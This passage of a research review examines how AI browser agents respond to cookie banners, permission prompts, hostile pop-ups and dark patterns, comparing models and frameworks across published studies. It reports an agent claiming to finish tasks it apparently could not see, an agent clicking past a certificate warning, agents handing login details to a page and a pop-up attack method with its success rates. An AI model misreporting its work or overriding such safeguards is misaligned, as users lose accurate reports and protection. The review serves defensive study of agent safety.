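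Most attempts to exploit PHP2Shell seem to have failed. The internet company Cloudflare had counted millions by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials reported no successes, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Later that month, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that some attacks had succeeded. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported on 28 October that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls in attacks on targets in four countries. Two days later, Whittaker wrote that the initial wave of mass hacking he and others expected had not come.

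The reports don't all agree. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, published on 4 November, describes an exploit that "ravages servers". In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. On balance, the reports suggest a limited number of serious break-ins rather than a mass compromise.

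This result doesn't refute the monoculture argument. One flaw exposed a huge number of servers at once, as the argument predicts, but exposure is only a precondition for harm. The advance fixes and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws probably both helped. The servers also weren't as uniform as the 70% figure suggests. On one common setup, an attacker could trigger one of the flaws before any of the website's own code ran, while on another the known attacks had to go through that code. A single case can't show how much each factor contributed.

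Constantin reported that the flaws also led Japan's banks to go offline, even though Japanese officials had seen no successful attack. If a serious flaw turned up in a popular agent framework, many companies might likewise switch off their agents on the same day.

The claim that one fix protects everyone also needs qualifying. On the day of the release, operators had to work out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had worked (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). Some products contain PHP without their users knowing. Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Red Hat issued advisories as companies checked their own products (Kovacs, *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The original fix was also incomplete, and a further round of fixes on 19 November included a correction to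 it (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

For agents, the speed of a fix would depend on who runs the software. A company that hosts an agent could fix it for all its customers at once, but developers who stay on one version of an open-source framework would, like PHP's operators, have to learn that the flaw affected them and then install the fix themselves.

### How a model's choice differs from a software flaw

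The comparison with PHP works best for handlers, because a model's choice can vary from one visit to the next. This difference is partly one of degree, since attacks on ordinary software can also depend on chance. According to The PHP Foundation, one of the PHP flaws required a request to reach the memory limit "at exactly the wrong moment", and randomised memory layouts make some other attacks work only occasionally.

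Variation in a model's choices also doesn't make agents' failures independent. Suppose the single framework still has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, but the flaw now deceives an agent on 30% of visits rather than all of them. Either all the agents have the flaw or none do, while the 30% chance applies separately to each visit. If every agent makes one visit, there is a 90% chance that the flaw deceives nobody and a 10% chance that it deceives about three in ten.

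The effect of sharing is clearest for a pair of agents. If both use the same framework, the chance that both are deceived is 10% × 30% × 30%, or 0.9%. If they use independent frameworks, each has a 3% chance of being deceived, so the chance for both is 3% × 3%, or 0.09%. Sharing a framework therefore makes a joint failure ten times as likely. The ratio would also be ten if the flaw worked on every visit, since the joint chance would be 10% for a shared framework and 1% for independent ones.

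The variation protects some agents, since seven in ten would get through a single visit unharmed. But an agent that met the same deception on five visits would have about an 83% chance of being deceived at least once, if each choice were independent.

Agents also differ from the older cases in how attacks reach them. The worms that worried Geer and his co-authors spread by themselves from one machine to the next, and attackers can contact a PHP server whenever they like. A deceptive web page can affect only the agents that visit it, which should slow an attack down unless the page is on a site that many agents already use.

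However, agents may be harder to repair. Nobody wants a memory error in PHP, so the maintainers can remove it for good once they have a working fix. But closing pop-ups and accepting dialogs are useful habits on most pages, and an agent without them would often get stuck. Rewriting the system prompt or retraining the model might only make the harmful response less frequent, and the developer would need repeated trials to measure the reduction.

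## How do agents answer cookie banners and permission requests?

Agents' habit of dismissing cookie banners is useful and would be hard to remove. Researchers have measured how people answer the same kind of banner, so agents' answers can be compared with theirs. If agents nearly always give the same answer where people's answers vary, this supports the claim that agents behave uniformly.

### How people answer

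In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues collected consent banners from websites and studied how their design influences people. (The GDPR, or General Data Protection Regulation, is the EU's main privacy law.) In *Designing Consent* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and Lin tested such designs during everyday browsing. For a week, their browser extension showed American participants one of six banners, chosen at random, on each new website they visited, and carried out their choices wherever it could.

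With a neutral banner, people accepted all cookies 61% of the time in their own browsing and 65% on sites the researchers sent them to. Moving the "reject" option behind a settings button cut refusals by 9.4% in their own browsing and 17.8% on the assigned sites. Changes in appearance had smaller effects. Putting "accept" at the top raised acceptance by at most 3.8%, and greying out the other buttons raised it by less than 2%.

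Defaults also mattered because many people closed the banner without choosing. In their own browsing, this was the second most common response, after accepting all cookies. About 52% of participants believed that closing a banner meant refusing cookies, but most US websites treat it as acceptance.

People's clicks on cookie banners are a poor guide to what they want. In *CookieEnforcer* (2022), 76% of participants accepted cookies on at least one site, and 48% of those participants said they didn't want to allow them. Most of this group felt the banner had forced them to accept. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a survey of about 1,000 internet users in which 24% said they accept all cookies, 21% reject all, and 33% customise their choices. An agent that always accepts would therefore give many users an answer they don't want, even if accepting is the most common human answer.

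### Agents with and without an instruction to refuse

*Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on agents. The researchers ran 24,120 trials with Browser Use on mock websites that each opened with a consent banner blocking the page. They varied the model, the banner design, the task (such as checking the weather or shopping) and the instructions. Some agents received no instruction about cookies, some were told to deny them all, and others received a task framed as an emergency.

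Without an instruction, agents accepted cookies in 84.5% of the trials where they made an explicit choice (5,213 of 6,169). When told to deny all cookies, they still accepted them in 14.4% of such trials (917 of 6,351).

Both rates leave out trials in which the agent never made an explicit choice, so they overstate how often a visit ended in acceptance. If the trials were split equally among the three instruction conditions (8,040 each), agents without an instruction would have accepted in about 65% of all their trials and made no explicit choice in about 23%. For agents told to refuse, the acceptance rate would fall from 14.4% to about 11%.

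With no instruction, all six models usually accepted. Acceptance ranged from 70.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 98.0% for GPT-4o-mini. The models differed much more when told to refuse. In trials with an explicit choice, GPT-4o-mini still accepted 46.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 25.6%, while the other four accepted 1.8% to 8.0% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 88.1% to 1.8%. Because most of the remaining acceptances came from two models, the overall rate of 14.4% doesn't describe any of the six well. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

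The banner's design mattered more than the model in whether agents accepted. Acceptance had an association of 0.64 with design and 0.26 with the model, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

| Banner design | Accepted, no instruction | Accepted, told to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No Decline | 100.0% | 46.7% |
| Pre-checked | 98.7% | 37.3% |
| Manipulative Language | 98.6% | 12.1% |
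| Highlighted Accept | 95.1% | 13.6% |
| Tricolor | 95.0% | 7.5% |
| Control | 92.0% | 5.2% |
| Invisible Label | 90.1% | 4.6% |
| Highlighted Decline | 61.8% | 1.0% |
| Consequence Banner | 24.6% | 2.8% |

Acceptance in the "No Decline" condition fell from 100% to 46.7%, but it would have stayed at 100% if the banner had offered only an "accept" button. There was probably another way to refuse, such as a settings screen, or else Saito and colleagues counted some other action as a refusal. Either way, refusing was presumably harder than on the other banners, so failures there are weaker evidence about whether an agent is willing to follow the instruction.

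This design has a large effect on the overall result. The simple average of the nine rates for agents told to refuse is 14.5%, almost exactly the overall figure, so the designs probably had similar numbers of trials. If so, "No Decline" and "Pre-checked" produced nearly two-thirds of these agents' acceptances. The other seven designs averaged less than 7%.

Agents may also be more sensitive than people to a banner's appearance. Highlighting the "decline" button cut agents' acceptance from 92.0% to 61.8%, while the visual changes that Farronato and colleagues tested barely affected people. The two experiments used different banners, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Highlighting the "accept" button had little effect, but agents already accepted so often that the rate could not rise much.

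Because every agent ran on Browser Use, the experiment can't show how agents on another framework would respond. It does suggest that the agents' responses came from the models rather than the framework, since a handler that accepted cookies automatically would have ignored the instruction to refuse. The response is mostly a trained habit that models from several companies share.

### A banner that agents didn't accept

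Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, got a very different result with manipulative wording. They built a working copy of an Austrian news site and asked agents to summarise the main article. The agents used an early version of Browser Use (0.1.41) with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.0 Flash. They tested each model ten times on each of three banners.

The first banner was a strip at the bottom of the page that visitors could ignore. Claude and Gemini accepted it every time, and GPT-4o never did. The framework and page were the same, so this difference must come from the models. The second banner blocked the page until the visitor chose, and the agents accepted it in 28 of 30 trials. The third was an overtly manipulative pop-up, with false urgency and a claim that nearly everybody accepts cookies. No agent accepted it in 30 trials.

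All three banners had an "Accept All" button, but "Deny All" was in a separate settings screen that no agent opened. The agents therefore neither accepted nor refused the third banner.

In *Invisible Consent*, by contrast, agents accepted the "Manipulative Language" banner in 98.6% of trials with an explicit choice. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Even if the true acceptance rate for Nitu and colleagues' third banner had been only 10%, the chance of no acceptances in 30 independent trials would be 4%.

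Part of the difference could come from how the researchers counted unanswered banners. *Machine-Readable Ads* counts them as not accepted, while *Invisible Consent* leaves them out of its rates. The second rule might have excluded all 30 trials with the manipulative pop-up in *Machine-Readable Ads*. But counting can't explain the whole difference, because agents in *Invisible Consent* did accept manipulative banners and agents in *Machine-Readable Ads* never did.

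The wording is a more promising explanation. Nitu and colleagues deliberately made the deception fairly obvious, with exaggerated and conflicting claims, and the models may have taken the pop-up for a scam or an advertisement. A banner that just describes tracking in flattering terms might not raise the same suspicion. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, and an agent that reads a page's code can sometimes find an article without answering the banner. Testing both banners on the same models and site, and recording unanswered banners separately, would help show whether the wording explains the difference.

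Until somebody does that, neither result should be generalized to all manipulative banners. The results for the plain blocking banner are clearer, because agents usually accepted it in both experiments. An agent that avoids suspicious-looking banners therefore doesn't necessarily keep its user safe.

### Eight products, one banner

Ukani and colleagues tested how eight finished products handle the shoe-price task, which experiments that vary the model on one framework can't show. The test page had a cookie banner with equally accessible buttons to accept or deny all cookies. The banner left the shoes visible in one version of the page and covered them in another. In a third, the price didn't appear until the visitor answered the banner.

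| Product | Shoes visible | Banner covers shoes | Price withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | Rejected | Closed | Accepted |
| Claude for Chrome | Ignored | Rejected | Rejected |
| ChatGPT Agent | Bypassed | Closed | Accepted |
| Perplexity Comet | Blocked banner | Blocked banner | Blocked banner |
| Amazon Nova Act | Ignored | Accepted | Accepted |
| Google Project Mariner | Consulted user | Consulted user | Consulted user |
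| Browserbase Director | Closed | Bypassed | Rejected |
| Browser Use with Chrome | Ignored | Bypassed | Accepted |
| Browser Use with Chromium | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

These responses vary much more than the 84.5% in *Invisible Consent* would suggest. Even Anthropic's two products responded differently when the page withheld the price. But the table gives only one response for each case, so it doesn't show how often a product would respond differently on another visit.

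Agents seem more likely to accept cookies when the page restricts access until they do. Claude Computer Use, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use with Chrome accepted cookies only when the page withheld the price, although ChatGPT Agent could have read the price in the page's source code. Every banner in *Invisible Consent* blocked the page, so its results may overstate how often agents accept banners that visitors can ignore. The news-site experiment complicates this, since two of its three models always accepted cookies when the banner was a strip at the bottom.

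A handler can replace the model's decision, as it did in Browser Use. When the framework ran with Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, it loaded an extension called "I still don't care about cookies", which got rid of cookie notices by accepting them. Browser Use ran with Chromium only if it found no installed copy of Chrome. Two people using the same version of the framework with the same model could therefore get different answers to a banner, depending on whether they had installed Chrome.

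This is the clearest case so far of a shared default that works against users who don't want tracking. The default is also unnecessary, since DuckDuckGo's rule set clears banners by refusing. But these tests date from 2025, before Browser Use 1.0.

Comet and Project Mariner took the decision away from the model in other ways. Comet's ad blocker stopped the banner from loading, so the site received no answer. Project Mariner told the user about the banner. Ukani and colleagues describe the message in one place as a notice that the agent would accept and in another as a question about how to proceed, which would give users much more control.

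### Permission requests

Websites can also ask the browser for permission to do things such as send notifications, use the webcam or read the visitor's location. Like JavaScript dialogs, these requests appear outside the page, so software usually has to answer them for the agent.

Ukani and colleagues tested how agents handle requests for notifications, the webcam, passkeys (a replacement for passwords) and storage access. Storage access lets content embedded from another site use its own stored data, including cookies. Only Claude Computer Use, Project Mariner and ChatGPT Agent could interact with the prompts. Browser Use automatically granted notifications and denied the webcam, while ChatGPT Agent and Director automatically denied notifications. Several products kept Chrome's behaviour of granting storage access automatically, which can help third parties track a user across websites.

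According to its source code, Browser Use granted the notification permission to make the browser harder to fingerprint, which had little to do with what users want. As with the old dialog handler, a programmer solved a technical problem in a way that also made a choice for every user.

Nitu and colleagues report that a location request initially stopped their agents from finishing the task in the news-site experiment. Browser Use got around the request by approving location access in advance, and OpenAI's Operator by rejecting it automatically.

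Permission requests fit the worry about shared routines better than cookie banners do. When Ukani and colleagues withheld the price until the agent answered a permission request, only Project Mariner changed its behaviour, by asking the user about notifications and storage access. The other products' answers didn't depend on the page, so somebody who knew the product and version could predict them. However, the answers differ between products.

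### Banners on live websites

Researchers can easily record an agent's choice on a mock site, but real banners are often harder to operate. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably showed them a privacy banner. The agents used Browser Use with five models. One of these models, OpenAI's o4-mini, also judged the record of each run, including its own, for whether the agent had noticed the banner, whether it had closed it, and whether it reported completing the task.

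Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the banner in every task, Llama 4 in 99%, o4-mini in 91% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54%. The agents closed it much less often. Of the tasks in which they noticed it, o4-mini and Llama 4 each closed it in about 18%, Claude in 7.5% and Gemini in less than 5%. The judge recorded only whether an agent closed the banner, so the results don't show whether the agent accepted or refused.

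DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, never detected the banner, but it still reported completing 54% of its tasks, more than any other model. Anupam and colleagues regard this as misleading the user. Some of those reports could be true, though, because a banner that covers a headline on the screen doesn't necessarily remove it from the text the model receives. Nobody checked the answers in this test, so it isn't clear how often R1 was wrong.

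If these results are typical, many agents on live sites neither accept nor refuse. Acceptance rates from mock sites would then be a poor estimate of how often agents agree to tracking in practice.

Agents also struggle when the user asks for particular cookie settings. In *WebSP-Eval*, Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues (2026) gave agents 24 such tasks on eight live websites, using their own software rather than Browser Use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 19, Gemini 3 Pro 16 and GPT-5.1 only 10. Gemma 3 27B, the only model with downloadable weights, completed two.

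Here the agents knew what the user wanted, so their failures reflect a lack of ability rather than a habit of accepting cookies. Cookie controls vary from site to site, and some use switches while others use radio buttons. In one task, GPT-5 mini chose the right settings but then kept opening and closing the cookie notice. Across all 200 of their privacy and security tasks, Ramesh and colleagues found that switches were a major cause of failure, because agents often clicked a switch that was already in the right position and so reversed the setting.

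Trying and failing to refuse cookies can have the same result as accepting them. Most of the sites in the cookie tasks started with all cookies active, so tracking stayed on when an agent gave up. Telling agents to refuse worked well for most models in *Invisible Consent*, but it would protect users less on sites where refusing takes several steps.

### How much harm a wrong answer does

Accepting cookies can let a website and its advertising partners record what a visitor does. It doesn't hand over a password, authorise a payment or let anybody run code on the user's computer. Agents' responses to cookie banners are therefore good evidence of how they behave, but they do little to show that an attacker could use this behaviour to do serious damage.

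How much privacy the user loses depends partly on the browser profile. If an agent starts with an empty profile and deletes it afterwards, as Hermes does by default, a tracking cookie from one task can't identify the user on the next. The risk is greater if the agent works in the user's everyday browser. Ukani and colleagues point out that some agents also have access to email, calendars and earlier conversations, so a website can learn about the user even when only the agent visits it.

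Refusing doesn't guarantee privacy either. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) cites an analysis of 97,000 EU websites in which 65.4% of the sites that offered a way to refuse still set analytics or advertising cookies after a refusal. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* gives a lower figure of 56% for European sites that kept tracking people who had refused. An agent that accepts cookies on such sites may change little, so the extra harm falls mainly on users of sites that would have respected a refusal.

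ITPro's figure had risen from 52% after Google changed one of its services, which illustrates how one company's decision can affect privacy on many websites at once. A widely used agent could have a similar effect from the visitor's side if it changed how it answers cookie banners.

Ukani and colleagues also ran some tests that come closer to a security compromise. They made 15 measurements in five areas: the agent's components, protection from dangerous websites, tracking across sites, responses to privacy requests, and leaks of personal information. They found 30 problems, at least two in every product. Six of the eight products showed no warning for a test page on Google's list of dangerous websites. Browser Use showed a warning about an untrusted certificate, but the Claude model running it clicked through to finish the task, which could let someone who controls the connection read a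 password. Claude Computer Use and Director gave a fictitious user's login details to a test page that didn't need them.

The 30 issues counted are not equally serious. In seven, a product sends data to a model on a company's servers, which is how most commercial AI works. Only five concern privacy requests: four products accepted cookies in at least one version of the page, and Browser Use automatically approved notifications.

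### Is an agent's click valid consent?

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given through a statement or a clear affirmative action. An agent's click is an action, but it may not indicate the wishes of a user who never saw the banner.

Saito and colleagues think such clicks may fail the requirements that consent be specific and informed. In their view, the agent signals consent that the user never gave, because someone who asks for the cheapest shoes hasn't said anything about tracking and doesn't know which companies want to track them or why.

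Takuya Kataiwa (片岩, 2026), a lead author on the experiment, goes further in a Japanese essay, *AIと共生するためのポストヒューマニズムデザイン* ("Posthumanist Design for Living with AI"). Kataiwa sets the law aside and argues that consent requires the person to take part at the moment of decision, so an agent's choice isn't consent merely because it matches what the user would have chosen. But an agent might visit a hundred sites for a single request, and Kataiwa acknowledges that asking users to review every choice would defeat the purpose of delegating it.

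A user could instead give instructions in advance. The blogger ava quotes a correspondent, Shugo Nozaki, who suggests that an agent with a sufficiently explicit policy might apply it more consistently than a tired or distracted person. The findings about people partly support this, since many accept cookies they don't want or misunderstand what closing a banner does. ava objects that European law requires specific consent, so a standing instruction to accept all cookies would be too broad. An instruction that named the site and the purpose of the tracking would be more likely to qualify, but few users would write one for every site they might visit.

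The objection applies much more to accepting than to refusing. Where European law requires consent for tracking, a website can't infer it from silence or a pre-ticked box, so an agent that refuses or ignores the banner doesn't change the user's legal position. Closing a banner is less safe in the United States, where most sites treat it as acceptance. Claude Computer Use, ChatGPT Agent and Director all closed the banner in one of Ukani and colleagues' tests, which could have allowed tracking on many American sites.

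The legal answer may also come too late to protect the user. Tracking systems often treat the click as permission whether or not it is valid, according to Saito and colleagues, and withdrawing that permission usually means finding a setting deep in the site. A user who doesn't know that the agent accepted has no reason to look for the setting.

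## How do agents respond to pop-ups and manipulative page designs?

Cookie banners can push visitors towards the answer the website's owner prefers. Shops, streaming services and news sites use similar designs to sell warranties, subscriptions and newsletters. If an agent clicks the wrong button there, the user can lose money as well as privacy, so these mistakes are closer than cookie-banner mistakes to the harm an attacker might want to cause.

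### Dark patterns before agents

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 and collected examples from shopping and travel websites. Colin Gray and colleagues later grouped his examples into broader categories, such as "nagging" (repeating the same request) and "obstruction". They then merged ten existing classifications into one, from which Ersoy and colleagues took their five families of dark patterns.

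*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) made the first large-scale count of dark patterns. Its crawler opened product pages, added items to the cart and went to the checkout on about 11,000 shopping sites. It found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of the sites, or about 11%, and popular sites were more likely to have them. The true share must be higher, because the crawler examined only text and a sample of each site's products. A 2024 review by consumer protection agencies, cited by Ersoy and colleagues, found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps it examined. The two counts used different samples and methods, so they don't show how much the practice has grown.

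Mathur and colleagues also identified 22 outside companies that supply shops with ready-made dark patterns. Many agents with the same habit may therefore encounter the same manipulative design on otherwise unrelated shopping sites.

### Pop-ups in 2024 and since

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, an early study of agents, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) added hostile pop-ups to 50 desktop tasks and 72 web tasks and tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On average, the agents clicked a pop-up in 86% of the steps where one was on the screen (the paper's "attack success rate"). Task success fell by 47%, from about 35% of tasks to about 18%. The clicks had no effect in this test, so the fall understates the harm that a pop-up leading to a malicious site could do.

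Telling agents to ignore pop-ups hardly helped. The attack success rate rose from 93.3% to 95.9% in one set-up and fell from 62.1% to 60.3% in another. A more specific instruction lowered the rate by about a quarter on average. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models couldn't tell the pop-ups from the rest of the screen.

The 86% figure applies when the attacker knows what the user asked the agent to do. Without that knowledge, the attack success rate fell by 61% on average. The drop matters a great deal for a deception aimed at many agents, because their users will have asked for different things.

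Newer models differ more from one another in how they respond. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) gave five models the same 45 shopping tasks, the same kind of page description and the same available actions. The prompt included only a warning that websites might not be trustworthy in some runs, and detailed safety rules in others. The table shows how often agents clicked a promotional pop-up once it appeared.

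| Model | Brief warning | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 41% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 100% | 34% |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out within two months of each other in 2025, so age doesn't explain the gap between them. The gap was even wider in a second pop-up scenario, where GPT-5.1 clicked 2% of the time and Claude clicked 100% of the time. The rules made GPT-4o much safer, but it often obeyed them by giving up on the task. Its completion rate was only 16% with the rules, compared with 13% without them.

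Resisting pop-ups also didn't protect a model from less obvious tricks. In two other scenarios, the site added an unrequested item to the cart or showed a total that didn't match the listed prices. With only the brief warning, every model that reached the checkout went ahead every time. With the detailed rules, the rate fell to between 11% and 27% for the added items but was still between 75% and 100% for the wrong total. GPT-5.1, which never clicked the promotional pop-up, accepted the wrong total in every run.

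The wrong-total test is harsh in that an agent can pass only by stopping. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026), which tests a defence on the same tasks, points out that the scenario specifies no safe way to complete the purchase. Even so, many users would want an agent to stop when the total is wrong.

### Four studies of dark patterns

Four controlled studies cover a wider range of dark patterns than pop-ups alone. Ersoy and colleagues built four websites (a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal) where they could switch 14 dark patterns on and off. They ran six agents three times on each of 88 pairings of a task with one dark pattern.

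*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 600 generated pages and 100 archived copies of real ones. Four models ran on the same simple framework, and two more ran on frameworks of their own. The agents completed at least 98.7% of the tasks on versions of the generated pages without dark patterns, so the tasks themselves were easy.

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to add dark patterns to 55 live websites, with 313 tasks to carry out on them. Of the 29 people who tried the tasks, 25 believed the dark patterns came from the websites. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on 16 sites built for the study, each with one dark pattern. It also tested 22 people, who did half the tasks alone and supervised an agent on the other half.

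| Study | Agents | How often agents fell for the dark pattern | How often people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ersoy and colleagues | Six, all with GPT-4o | 12–72%, average 41% | No comparison |
| Cuvin and colleagues, generated pages | Six | 60–79% | 31% |
| Cuvin and colleagues, real pages | Six | 55–71% | 33% |
| Guo and colleagues | Five | 32–38% | 33% |
| Tang and colleagues | Six | Operator on none of 16 patterns, three others on six each | 28% |

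(The last human figure is a simple average over the 16 patterns.)

In every study that tested people, they fell for roughly three in ten dark patterns. The results for agents vary far more. GPT-5 fell for 71% of the generated dark patterns in *DECEPTICON* but 32% of those in *SusBench*, though it ran on a different framework there.

The choice of dark patterns probably explains much of this. The two studies had similar results for extras that a site has already added or selected. Agents fell for 50% to 86% of the "sneaking" designs in *DECEPTICON* and 63% to 87% of the "preselection" designs in *SusBench*. The results differ sharply for social proof, or claims that a product is popular. Agents fell for it 60% to 94% of the time in *DECEPTICON* but about 7% of the time in *SusBench*, and all six of Tang and colleagues' agents avoided it.

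One possible reason is that the claims differed in their relevance to the task. In an example from *SusBench*, the claim promotes a free trial that the user never asked for, so an agent can ignore it. In some *DECEPTICON* tasks, the agent has to choose the "best" product and may reasonably treat popularity as evidence of quality. If so, an agent's resistance depends on how much of the decision the user leaves to it, and an overall percentage is hard to interpret without the list of tasks.

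*DECEPTICON*'s generated pages may also have been unusually hard for agents, because its pipeline used an agent's attempts as feedback to make the dark patterns more difficult. This can't fully explain the high rates, since they were nearly as high on copies of real pages.

### Does the framework make a difference?

Ersoy and colleagues come closest to isolating the framework's effect. They ran six complete agents on the same model, GPT-4o, and the results differed very widely. The last column below, calculated from their breakdown of outcomes, covers only the runs in which the agent finished its task.

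| Agent | Fell for the dark pattern | Finished the task | Fell for it, among finished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 72% | 56% | 72% |
| Browser Use | 69% | 60% | 77% |
| DoBrowser | 46% | 46% | 64% |
| VisualWebArena | 31% | 19% | 31% |
| WebArena | 15% | 23% | 22% |
| Agent-E | 12% | 30% | 28% |

The bottom three agents look safe partly because they often fail their tasks. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of 50 runs in which these agents failed the task without falling for the dark pattern. In most of them, the agent stalled, or failed before it reached the part of the site where the dark pattern could do harm. The gap between these agents and the others remains when only finished tasks count, but these agents may have finished mainly the tasks whose dark patterns were easy to avoid.

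Skyvern and DoBrowser are a fairer comparison because they completed similar shares of tasks when there were no dark patterns, 72% and 73%. Skyvern fell for 72% of the dark patterns and DoBrowser for 46%. The software around the model therefore seems to affect how often agents fall for dark patterns, even when their abilities are similar.

Ersoy and colleagues then ran Skyvern, Browser Use and Agent-E with each of three models. Averaged over the three agents, the rates were 51% for GPT-4o, 54% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Skyvern's rate changed little between models, but Agent-E's depended heavily on the model, so a framework that is relatively safe with one model may not be safe with another.

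Cuvin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the weakness lies mainly in the models, but their evidence is weak. Four models on the same simple framework had similar rates, between 71% and 79%, and the two agents on other frameworks did better, at 68% and 60%. Those two agents also used different models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the framework from that of the model. Similar results from different models on one framework would fit a framework effect at least as well as a model effect.

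*SusBench* directly compares two frameworks running the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, which avoided 66% of the dark patterns in Browser Use and 62% in Anthropic's own Computer Use software. Browser Use avoided 93% of pop-up advertisements, against 66% for Computer Use, but only 47% of advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, against 84% for Computer Use. Each of these percentages is based on about 30 runs, and neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Guo and colleagues suggest that these differences come from what each framework shows the model. Browser Use marks the elements the agent can click, which can make a close button easier to find, but its markings sometimes left out the word "Advertisement" beside a button.

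Changing only how a page is described to an agent often has little effect on its behavior. Zhang and colleagues tested the same five models on the same desktop tasks and found an average attack success rate of 93% with plain screenshots and 92% with screenshots whose elements were labeled. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 three kinds of page description, and it avoided the pop-ups and accepted the wrong total with all three. The larger differences between complete agents may come from their prompts, their available actions or how they condense a page, but nobody has tested these factors separately.

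To predict an agent's behaviour, it would be most useful to know both its model and its framework, since neither is enough alone. A popular framework with a default model could give a great many agents the same combination.

### Do agents fail where people do?

In *SusBench*, Guo and colleagues found no detectable difference overall between how people and agents responded to manipulative designs. Both avoided nearly all designs that make one button more prominent, and about nine in ten that rely on guilt or false popularity. Both did badly with preselected options, confusingly worded questions and hidden information.

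The hidden-information result deserves less weight than the others. Guo and colleagues counted a failure whenever somebody didn't open the text that concealed an extra fee, even if the fee wouldn't have changed their decision. The 29 participants were also young, well educated and used to shopping online, so other people might do worse than these agents.

In *DECEPTICON*, agents fell for manipulative designs much more often than people did. The gaps were largest for social proof, where people fell for 18% of the designs, and for obstruction, where people fell for 44% and agents for 86% to 100%.

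Tang and colleagues found that people and agents had trouble with many of the same designs, but for different reasons. People skimmed the page or assumed that a request was normal. Several, for example, thought they had to create an account. Agents concentrated on finishing the task. When a site slipped an extra item into the cart, 70% of people removed it, while all four agents built on Browser Use bought it. OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use avoided this trick.

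Operator and Claude Computer Use also sometimes stopped to ask the user as a precaution, which the Browser Use agents never did. Operator asked in five of the 16 tasks and avoided the dark pattern in the other 11. Whether asking helps depends on how the user answers. In Tang and colleagues' second experiment, participants watched recordings of Operator at work and could approve or reject its actions. In the 11 tasks where Operator had avoided the dark pattern on its own, at least 91% of participants avoided it too. In the five tasks where it had asked, the share ranged from 25% to 82%.

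On average across the 16 tasks, people still avoided more of the dark patterns when supervising an agent (85%) than when working alone (72%). But they reported noticing fewer of them while supervising, and some looked only at the product the agent had picked. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the figures for individual patterns are rough.

### Clearing an obstacle or misjudging a choice

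An agent can click the wrong button for at least two reasons. It may be trying to clear an obstacle and press whatever lets the task continue, hardly considering what the button does. Or it may consider the page's claims and draw the wrong conclusion. The first behavior is much more like a shared routine because the agent could repeat it on almost any task, while the second depends more on what the user asked for.

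Two of the agents Ersoy and colleagues tested, Skyvern and Browser Use, often behaved as if they were clearing obstacles. They fell for 94% and 89% of obstruction designs, which tend to appear early and block the task, compared with 74% and 59% of sneaking designs, which don't block the page. Skyvern avoided one pop-up when it appeared alone but fell for it when it appeared alongside two other obstacles. These results fit the cookie-banner tests, in which several products accepted cookies only when the page withheld something.

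But when Zhang and colleagues left their pop-ups blank, agents clicked them in less than 4% of steps. Reflex alone therefore can't explain the 86%, and the text in the pop-ups must have persuaded or confused the models.

An agent can correctly close a pop-up and still reason its way into following it later. Cuvin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged it to hurry and buy a particular one. When the model was allowed only a little reasoning, it dismissed the pop-up as marketing and later chose another product. When it was allowed much more, it also closed the pop-up, but it later reasoned that the promotion might be a sign of quality and bought the promoted air fryer. In another case, a model recognized that a question used a deceptive double negative but still gave the answer it was trying to avoid.

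Agents can also notice a problem and not act on it. In Tang and colleagues' test of a preselected box for sharing information, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noted that the box was ticked, but neither unticked it. Claude also noticed a duplicate item in the cart but went on to pay. Agents often avoided dark patterns without recognising them, too. No agent recognised more than six of the 16 patterns, yet most avoided ten or more, often because they picked the first or cheapest option.

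This evidence comes largely from models' written reasoning, which can be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues found cases where an agent's written reasoning never mentioned the pop-up but its next click followed the pop-up's instruction.

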